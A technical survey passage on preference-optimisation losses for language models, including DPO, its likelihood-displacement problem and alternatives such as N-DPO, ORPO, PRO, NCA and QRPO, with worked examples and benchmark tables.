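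This can happen because the logits all depend on the same hidden embedding. For single-token responses, the softmax denominators cancel, so the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ is +1 for the preferred token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's and zero for all the others. If training could adjust each logit separately, the preferred token's probability would always rise. But each logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding with the token's row $W_v$ in the output matrix. Gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes each token's logit in proportion to the dot product of its row with that direction.

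Consider a model with two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens. Suppose one training step adds the row for "No" minus the row for "Never", which is (−0.5, 1), to the hidden embedding and leaves the rows unchanged:

| Token | Row | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 1) | +0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
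| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.50 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 16 to 56, so the DPO loss falls even though "No" has become less likely. The subtraction removes most of what the two negative answers have in common, and the remaining direction points more towards "Yes" than "No".

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at all the prefixes matter as well. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

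$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and predict more displacement when it is high. They tested this on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two preference datasets, by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a set stood in the ranking, the further its preferred responses fell, and in low-scoring sets they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as a cause.

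### When displacement made a model less safe

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled the responses, with refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

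Training reduced the refusal rate on these prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Some prompts that had produced two refusals before training produced a harmful answer afterward. Training only on pairs of two refusals was enough to cause the drop, and so was training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. In this dataset, filtering worked only when Razin and colleagues discarded at least 85% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) challenges such filtering and reports better results from keeping difficult pairs and training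 on them differently. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps them, but uses them as signals about which response is better rather than as direct inputs to a DPO-style loss.

The safety experiment is strong evidence that displacement can be harmful, but it used small models and an unusually high proportion of similar pairs. DPO often improves general instruction-following, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. Asadi and colleagues found that their best models usually gave some unrated answers more probability. Where the lost probability goes therefore matters more than how much is lost. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that this probability can go to the response that was already the most likely, which may be good or bad.

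### Conserving the probability of the pair

Im and colleagues address displacement by penalising changes in the total length-normalised probability of the two rated responses:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. N-DPO adds this penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO, which is already length-normalised.

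If the responses in the earlier table are one token long, length normalisation changes nothing. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.016 for the first trained policy, whose probabilities total 0.3, and 0.360 for the second, whose probabilities total 0.03. The complete losses are 0.675 and 1.019, which breaks the tie in favour of the first policy. A policy with probabilities of 0.133 and 0.067 has the same ratio and no penalty.

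Asadi and colleagues had already proposed one penalty on changes in the pair's total raw probability and another that keeps the sum of the two log-ratios near zero. The second penalty did better in their comparisons with DPO. Im and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities instead, so the total their penalty conserves is not a probability. Suppose two 100-token responses each have a length-normalised probability of 0.5, and training moves one to 0.55 and the other to 0.45. The penalty is zero, although the pair's total raw probability has grown about 6,900-fold.

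Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. They measured quality by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They also measured how much preference training changed the models' average score on seven general benchmarks.

| Model and measure | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, win rate (%) | 23.7 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
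| Mistral-7B-Instruct, benchmark change | −2.8 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rate (%) | 21.7 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, benchmark change | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, win rate (%) | 9.0 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, benchmark change | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. The results for N-SimPO were mixed. For Llama, N-DPO's win rate was 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, although the paper's text gives more than 20%.

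N-DPO differs from DPO in both the penalty and the length normalisation. In a separate test that kept the normalisation, adding the penalty raised the win rate over $\lambda = 0$ by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo, so the penalty's own contribution looks modest. The N-DPO scores in that test differ from those in the main comparison (29.4% against 25.0% for Llama), so subtracting one set of results from the other would not reliably show how much of the gain comes from normalisation.

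### A few tokens carry most of the change

Im and colleagues also measured how much each token's log-probability changed. After DPO training of Llama, most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically about 10. A drop of 10 makes that token, and therefore the whole response, about 22,000 times less likely. It need not affect the rest of the text, which helps explain how a model can write better answers while the probability it assigns to the preferred responses falls sharply.

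By a rough estimate from the published counts, the 4.9% of tokens that counted as outliers in Mistral after DPO account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability. In OLMo, the outliers are 1.8% of tokens and account for about the same share. Many of the outliers are ordinary tokens such as line breaks, full stops and "the".

N-DPO reduced the extreme falls in Llama. In OLMo, the worst fall shrank from 57 to 28, but more tokens became outliers. In Mistral, the average outlier worsened from −4.1 to −6.0 and the worst from −23 to −40. The researchers tuned each method separately and used a learning rate about three times higher for N-DPO than for DPO on every model, which may have contributed to the larger changes. Mistral's win rate still improved, so fewer outliers cannot be the only reason N-DPO works.

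The gradient of a log-probability contains a division by the probability, which Im and colleagues give as the reason the penalty acts mainly on unlikely tokens. The softmax largely offsets this division. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and almost 1 for a token with probability one in ten million. The unlikely token therefore receives a push about ten times as strong, rather than the millions of times that the division alone would imply.

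### The partition function as an explanation

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the loss leaving out the partition function. In their example, a model gives responses A, B and C likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and is trained on a preference for B over A. The likelihoods of A and B fall while C's stays the same, so the partition function drops below 1, and dividing by it raises the probability of C.

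A language model cannot go through these steps. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, as Im and colleagues themselves note when they introduce the penalty. If A and B fall, C has to rise by the same total amount. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ gives the same result when it takes the place of the reward in the partition function:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$$

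Its logarithm is zero throughout training. Putting this term back into the loss would change neither the loss nor the gradient.

The single-token experiments are also evidence against the explanation, because displacement still occurs there even though the model computes the sum over all responses exactly. A model with separately adjustable logits would have the same DPO loss, with the same term missing, but its preferred token would never lose probability. The better explanation is that the loss does not fix the pair's total probability, and the parameters that responses share determine whether that total rises or falls.

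The objection is weaker for SimPO and N-DPO, because length-normalised probabilities do not have a fixed total over all responses. But the penalty does not measure that total either. It assumes that the two rated responses should together keep the share they had under the reference model, which the RLHF objective does not imply. In the three-response example, the best policy reduces the combined probability of A and B from 0.80 to 0.47, because C is better than both. A penalty that held A and B at 0.80 would keep the model from reaching that policy.

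For long responses, the pair's own probability is also far too small to matter directly. A 100-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so losing all of it would free almost nothing for other responses. The penalty can make a practical difference only because the parameters it protects also affect many similar responses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) instead attributes the underdetermination to an oversimplified regulariser, and approximates the full regulariser by treating unrated responses as a group.

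### Other losses that use the same ratio

DPO is one member of a larger family of losses that avoid the partition function. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from a property of the best policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left( \frac{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

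Every term on the right side comes from the reference model and the raters. The ratios for all pairs of responses would determine the whole policy, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A dataset with one pair per prompt gives only one of these ratios for each prompt.

Training tries to match a model ratio,

$$R_\theta = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^{\beta}$$

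to $R_{\text{data}}$, the odds that a rater would choose the response labelled as rejected. The mismatch is a Bregman divergence. Write $a$ for $R_{\text{data}}$ and $b$ for $R_\theta$. The divergence is the gap, measured at $a$, between a convex function $h$ and the line that touches it at $b$:

$$h(a) - \big[\, h(b) + (a - b)\, h'(b) \,\big]$$

Nobody knows $R_{\text{data}}$ for an individual pair. But multiplying the probability of one label by $R_{\text{data}}$ gives the probability of the opposite label. The average of $h'(R_\theta)\,R_{\text{data}}$ is therefore the average of $h'$ with the two responses swapped, which turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Leaving out a constant, the Bregman preference optimisation (BPO) loss is

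$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ h'(R_\theta)\, R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta) \big]$$

One choice of $h$ gives $\log(1 + R_\theta)$, which is DPO. Another gives $R_\theta + \log R_\theta$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all of these losses lead to the same best policy. In practice, they differ in how much they weight each pair.

Kim and colleagues recommend a version called scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has an adjustable exponent $\lambda$ unrelated to the penalty strength above. At the start of training, $R_\theta$ is 1, and SBA and DPO push the two implicit rewards apart equally strongly. When $R_\theta$ has fallen to 0.1, DPO's push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.09, while SBA's has risen to 0.80 if $\lambda = 0.5$. SBA thus concentrates on pairs that the model already separates clearly. For positive $\lambda$ and a single label per pair,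 the loss has no lower limit, so a developer has to rely on a small learning rate or early stopping to keep the ratio from falling toward zero.

The reported results are good. In a dialogue test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, with GPT-4 as the judge, SBA's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and were also more varied. In the version Kim and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, adding BPO to SimPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval2 from 53.7% to 55.9%.

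The policy is still underdetermined. In the example where one policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.02 and 0.01, $R_\theta$ is 0.933 for both policies, so every BPO loss based on this ratio is the same for both.

A loss can break the tie by transforming each response's probability ratio before the subtraction. Pipano and colleagues do this in SquaredPO, which replaces the logarithm of the ratio, $\log t$, with $(\log t)/t$. The corresponding penalty is lowest at $t = 1$, so it does not reward a fall in probability. But in the example, SquaredPO breaks the tie in favour of the displaced policy, the one with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, whose loss is 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the policy with 0.2 and 0.1. Any protection against displacement therefore has to come from how training proceeds. A modest fall in the rejected response's probability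 makes the loss small, and the gradient then fades. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality.

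## Use totals that are known without summing

DPO's subtraction removes the partition function, but it also removes the level that the two rated responses share, which leaves the policy underdetermined. A loss can keep that level by using a total over all responses that has a simple formula. The most obvious is the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is 1. Other methods learn scores that are already normalised, or change the reward so that its partition function is easy to write down.

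### The probability of all the other responses

If a model gives response $y$ a probability of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, all the other responses together have a probability of $1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This total is exact and costs one subtraction. A loss could therefore discourage a rejected response by encouraging the model to write anything else:

$$-\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

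Suppose the rejected response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Its probability is $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the fraction in the gradient has the same value. Supervised fine-tuning multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by −1, so this loss's gradient is about $10^{30}$ times smaller. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds $1 - 8 \times 10^{-31}$ to 1, so the computed loss is zero.

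The difficulty is that the fraction shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. It is 1 for a single token with a probability of 0.5, and about 0.001 for ten such tokens. A long response has so little of the total probability that ruling it out completely would barely change the probabilities of the other responses.

The complement does not help with the preferred response either. If all the alternatives count as one rival, the probabilities of the preferred response and the rival add up to 1, so the loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning, as the full-space loss on plain log-probabilities does at $\tau = 1$.

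### ORPO's odds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, get a usable gradient by applying the same idea to length-normalised probabilities. They started from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained the small model OPT-350M only on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue preferences, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. Their loss adds a penalty based on odds:

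$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The formula follows the restatement in *RainbowPO* (2024), which uses the length-normalised probability in both terms. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate fine-tuning stage.

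If the preferred response has a length-normalised probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds ratio is 2.25. The fine-tuning term is 0.511 and the odds term is 0.368. Weighting the odds term by $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, gives a total loss of 0.548, so the odds term is a small correction.

For the 100-token response, $\bar\pi_\theta$ is 0.5, so the odds are 1. The derivative of $-\log(1 - \bar\pi_\theta)$ with respect to the response's total log-probability is 0.01, compared with $8 \times 10^{-31}$ when the raw probability replaces $\bar\pi_\theta$.

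But $1 - \bar\pi_\theta$ is not the probability of the alternatives. It is closer to the chance that the model departs from the response at a typical position. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to write the response than not, which would give the 100-token response an even chance of being written. In the earlier model with four possible responses, aa has a probability of 0.4 and a length-normalised probability of 0.63, so $1 - \bar\pi_\theta$ is 0.37. The other three responses have a total probability of 0.60, and their length-normalised probabilities add up to 1.26.

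ORPO is therefore a pairwise loss with an unusual scale, and it contains no total over all responses. The scale affects how strongly it pushes:

$$\nabla \log \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\nabla \log \bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The denominator multiplies the push by 1.1 when $\bar\pi_\theta$ is 0.1, by 2 when it is 0.5 and by 10 when it is 0.9. The amplification therefore grows with the likelihood. The paper's text incorrectly describes it as occurring when the likelihood is low.

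On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 had a win rate of 6.35% after ORPO and 0.78% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The best Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO reached 12.20%, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr-β, which another team had trained from the same base model with DPO. The whole training procedure differs in both comparisons, so they do not show how much the odds contribute. The scores are also low by the standards of 2025, when models of similar size reached 40% to 50% on the length-controlled version of the benchmark.

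### Splitting the DPO loss in two

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) uses the true complement. It starts by rewriting the DPO loss. Take any two responses, let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers the first, and let $d$ be the first implicit reward minus the second. The average DPO loss for this pair is $-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$. Since $\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d) = d$, this is exactly equal to

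$$\underbrace{-\left(p - \tfrac12\right) d}_{\text{optimiser}} \; \underbrace{- \tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)}_{\text{regulariser}}$$

Only the optimiser depends on the raters. The regulariser is what the DPO loss would be if raters chose by tossing a coin, and it is lowest when $d = 0$.

Averaging the loss over all pairs of responses gives a separate term for each response, $-\beta\, s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half. This score can come from comparisons, thumbs-up feedback or numerical ratings, so the same loss works for several kinds of feedback.

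The regulariser, averaged over all pairs, is smallest only when every response has the same implicit reward. Since probabilities add up to 1, the policy must then equal the reference model. With a single rated pair, the regulariser limits only the gap in implicit reward between those two responses, so both can lose probability together without increasing it. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* identifies this truncation from all pairs to one as the source of DPO's underdetermination.

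Computing the full regulariser is infeasible because $10^{511}$ possible responses form more than $10^{1000}$ pairs. One could sample additional responses, but according to the paper, generation is 10 to 100 times slower than training, and any finite sample leaves the responses outside it unrestrained.

### Grouping everything that nobody rated

PRO instead treats all unrated responses as a single item, the hyper response $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated responses, so the program can calculate it from numbers that DPO already uses. A preference pair then gives three items to compare. The rated responses keep their real label, and each comparison with $\mathcal{H}$ gets a coin-toss label. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

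$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \frac12 \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \big[ \log \sigma(\hat r_y - \hat r_{\mathcal{H}}) + \log \sigma(\hat r_{\mathcal{H}} - \hat r_y) \big]$$

$$\hat r_{\mathcal{H}} = \beta \log \frac{1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Three theorems describe the optimum, on the assumption that training can adjust every response's probability freely:

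- Theorem 4.1 compares the grouped loss with the one that has the full regulariser. If both have an optimum, the two optima give each rated response the same probability and the unrated responses the same total. Grouping loses control only over how that total is divided.
- Theorem 4.2 guarantees that an optimum exists if the weight of the regulariser, $\alpha$, is above some threshold. Below it, the loss might keep falling as a response's probability approaches zero.
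- Theorem 4.3 gives a sufficient weight for preference pairs, $\alpha \geq 1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the share of the regulariser's sampling weight on rated responses. The loss above has $\eta = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 9/4$, so it just meets the condition.

At the optimum, the total probability of the unrated responses is a constant $C$ times their total probability under the reference model. The ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model is above $C$ for responses that raters favoured and below $C$ for those they disfavoured.

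In the earlier example of underdetermination, the two rated responses had reference probabilities of 0.1 each. With $\beta = 1$, the PRO loss has a single optimum, found by setting its gradient to zero. The preferred response gets a probability of 0.201, the rejected one 0.044, and everything else 0.755. Dividing by the reference probabilities gives ratios of 2.01, 0.44 and 0.94, which rank as the theory requires.

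### What the group contributes when it is nearly everything

In this example the group has a moderate probability. For responses of ordinary length, its probability is almost exactly 1. Let $S_\theta$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ be the total probabilities of the rated responses under the two models. When both are small,

$$\hat r_{\mathcal{H}} = \beta \log (1 - S_\theta) - \beta \log (1 - S_{\text{ref}}) \approx \beta\, (S_{\text{ref}} - S_\theta)$$

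For two 100-token responses with token probabilities of 0.5, each total is about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$. The group's implicit reward and its gradient are therefore practically zero, for the same reason that the complement was useless on its own. The researchers acknowledge this in the paper's appendix and set $\hat r_{\mathcal{H}}$ to zero in all their reported experiments.

The part of the loss that compares a rated response with the group then simplifies to

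$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\hat r_y) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\hat r_y) = \log 2 + \log \cosh \frac{\hat r_y}{2} \approx \log 2 + \frac{\hat r_y^2}{8}$$

PRO for preference pairs, as tested, is DPO plus a penalty that pulls each response's implicit reward towards zero. The code no longer computes a total over the alternatives. Zero is still the right level because the unrated responses, taken as a group, can hardly gain or lose probability, so their implicit reward stays at zero. The rated responses can be higher or lower. The simplified loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are 0.756 for the preferred response and −0.756 for the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the preferred response about 1,900 times more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one about 1,900 times less likely.

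The simplification is unsafe for very short answers. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have reference probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, and training changes them to 0.90 and 0.07. The combined probability of all other answers then falls from 0.05 to 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is −0.051 for that group and 0.012 for "Yes", so setting the group's reward to zero would distort the comparison.

### Experiments with PRO

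The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$. During training with DPO, the responses became much longer and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell sharply. With PRO, length and win rate stayed near their early values. KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, increased the average length from 113.6 to 235.6 and lowered the win rate by 6.64%. PRO also raised the probabilities of preferred responses, which the theorems alone could not guarantee for a network whose responses share parameters.

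The table gives each method's best results over a range of $\beta$ values when training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. One version of PRO learned from pairs and the other from good-or-bad labels.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | PRO, pairs | PRO, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 18.36 | 17.39 | 20.21 | 20.46 |
| MT-Bench score | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, instruction following (%) | 19.22 | 25.69 | 29.02 | 30.13 |
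| ARC, science questions (%) | 61.77 | 55.38 | 61.26 | 59.81 |

The gain on IFEval is large, while the others are modest, and DPO remains slightly ahead on ARC.

A harsher test discarded 99% of the responses labelled good in HH-RLHF. At the default weight of $\alpha = 2.5$, PRO's win rate fell to 5.57%, and the model produced repeated, meaningless tokens. KTO's win rate was 22.56%. Multiplying $\beta$ by 10 or 100 did not restore either method's performance, but increasing $\alpha$ to 17.5 raised PRO's win rate to 57.21%.

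The difference arises because the slope of the penalty, $\log \cosh(\hat r/2)$, never exceeds one half, however far the implicit reward drifts. Increasing $\beta$ makes the pull reach its maximum sooner, but only $\alpha$ raises that maximum relative to the optimiser. The final score is higher than PRO's 53.37% with the full dataset, but the researchers tuned $\alpha$ for the reduced dataset and used the default for the full one.

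### Scores that are already normalised

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) fixes the level of the scores through a different question. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing a single response, with equal chances, from either the reference model or the best policy. The probability that it came from the best policy is

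$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi^*(y \mid x)} = \sigma\left( \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

A classifier that learns to guess the source therefore has to learn the log-ratio itself, whereas DPO needs only the difference between two of them. With the implicit reward as the classifier's score, the loss for $K$ responses with ratings $r_1, \dots, r_K$ is

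$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log \sigma(\hat r_i) - \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma(-\hat r_i)$$

The weights $q_i$ are proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$ and add up to 1, and $\alpha$ now stands for a temperature. The first part pushes implicit rewards up, most strongly for highly rated responses, and the second pushes them all down equally. For a preference pair, letting the temperature approach zero gives

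$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12 \big[ \log \sigma(-\hat r_w) + \log \sigma(-\hat r_l) \big]$$

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss pushes the preferred response's reward $\hat r_w$ up and the rejected response's reward $\hat r_l$ down equally strongly. The upward push ends when $\hat r_w$ reaches $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but nothing stops $\hat r_l$ from falling.

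Like PRO, this loss distinguishes the two policies that DPO treats as equal in the underdetermination example. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, and its values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | Policy with 0.20 and 0.10 | Policy with 0.02 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| PRO | 2.046 | 2.057 |
| NCA | 1.370 | 1.377 |

The theory behind NCA assumes that the scores are self-normalised, meaning that the average of $e^{\hat r}$ over the reference model's responses is 1. This is always true when $\beta = 1$, because the average then equals the sum of the policy's probabilities. Chen and colleagues also allow other values of $\beta$, for which it generally fails. In the earlier three-response example, the normalised reward of C is 0.97. To reach it at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would have to make C about 17,000 times more likely than its reference probability of 0.20, which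 is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Long responses rarely reach this limit because their probabilities are so small.

NCA still relies on some sampling. When the data contain ratings, it estimates the reward-tilted partition function from the $K$ rated responses and uses that estimate to compute the weights in the first part of the loss. A related method, InfoNCA, compares those responses with one another and reduces to DPO for a preference pair.

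Chen and colleagues compared the pairwise loss with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset for complex reasoning. The average below covers eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. All numbers are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
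| Mixtral 8×7B, average | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, MATH | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |

DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses during training, while NCA raised it. This difference matters more for reasoning than for conversation, because the preferred response to a reasoning problem is often the correct solution.

The smaller model's 11-point gain calls for some caution because about 86% of it comes from two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. Chen and colleagues also had not fine-tuned this model on UltraInteract first, so NCA may have been substituting for supervised fine-tuning. The larger model had already had that training, and NCA added only 1.6 points to its score. NCA's main advantage for the larger model was avoiding the 6-point loss that DPO caused.

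Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may be the better choice for general instruction-following. The Mistral-7B experiments in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* partly support this. NCA scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (17.21% versus 18.36%) but higher on MT-Bench (6.03 versus 5.52).

### A reward with a known distribution

The partition function of the best policy also becomes easy if one is free to choose the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, begin by writing it as an average over the reference model's responses:

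$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \big]$$

This average depends on the responses only through their rewards, so the distribution of rewards is enough to calculate $Z(x)$. The average is the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at $1/\beta$, and many standard distributions have a formula for it.

Real rewards follow no standard distribution, so Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) transforms them. It replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

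$$r_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big\{ r(x,y') \leq r(x,y) \big\}$$

If ties are negligible, this new reward is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, since 30% of the reference model's responses are in its bottom 30%, and so on. The average is then a simple integral:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{1/\beta} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, so $Z_q$ is about 2,202.5 and $\beta \log Z_q$ is 0.770 for every prompt.

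Now nothing needs to cancel. The implicit reward of the best policy is $r_q - \beta \log Z_q$, and training can fit it by ordinary regression, one response at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \Big( \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \big[ r_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z_q \big] \Big)^2$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of the policy in training, and the square brackets hold its target.

The targets at $\beta = 0.1$ are:

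| Quantile of the response | Target implicit reward | Target probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10.0 |

Only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should become more likely, and they make up 90% of the best policy's output. Matrenok and colleagues say this policy is approximately what you get by drawing $1/\beta + 1$ responses, here 11, and keeping the best one.

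The drawback of the exact formula is that the best policy for the quantile reward differs from the best policy for the original reward. The top response gets the same target whether it is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

### When rewards have only a few values

The uniform formula is wrong when rewards take only a few values. Suppose a programming task either passes or fails, and 30% of the reference model's answers pass. The quantile is 1 for a pass and 0.7 for a failure. At $\beta = 0.1$, the true partition function is $0.7e^7 + 0.3e^{10}$, or about 7,376, while the uniform formula gives 2,202.5. The correct target makes a passing answer 2.99 times as likely as under the reference model, so passes have a total probability of 0.90. The uniform formula would make it 10 times as likely, giving passes an impossible total probability of 3.

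Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for this case, to be used when the reward has fewer than about ten possible values. It requires the frequency of each value, which must be estimated by sampling from the reference model. In their coding experiment, the reward was the fraction of roughly 100 tests passed, and they treated it as continuous.

### The noise moves to the quantile

QRPO uses the exact value of $Z_q$ but estimates the quantile. Before training, it samples between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model and scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the fraction of these scores that are less than or equal to its own score.

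The paper's appendices compare this with keeping the original reward and estimating $Z$ from the same samples. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and $n$ is very large, the standard deviations of the two estimates are

$$\text{sd}\big(\beta \log \hat Z\big) \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n} \sqrt{e^{s^2/\beta^2} - 1}, \qquad \text{sd}(\hat r_q) = \sqrt{\frac{r_q (1 - r_q)}{n}}$$

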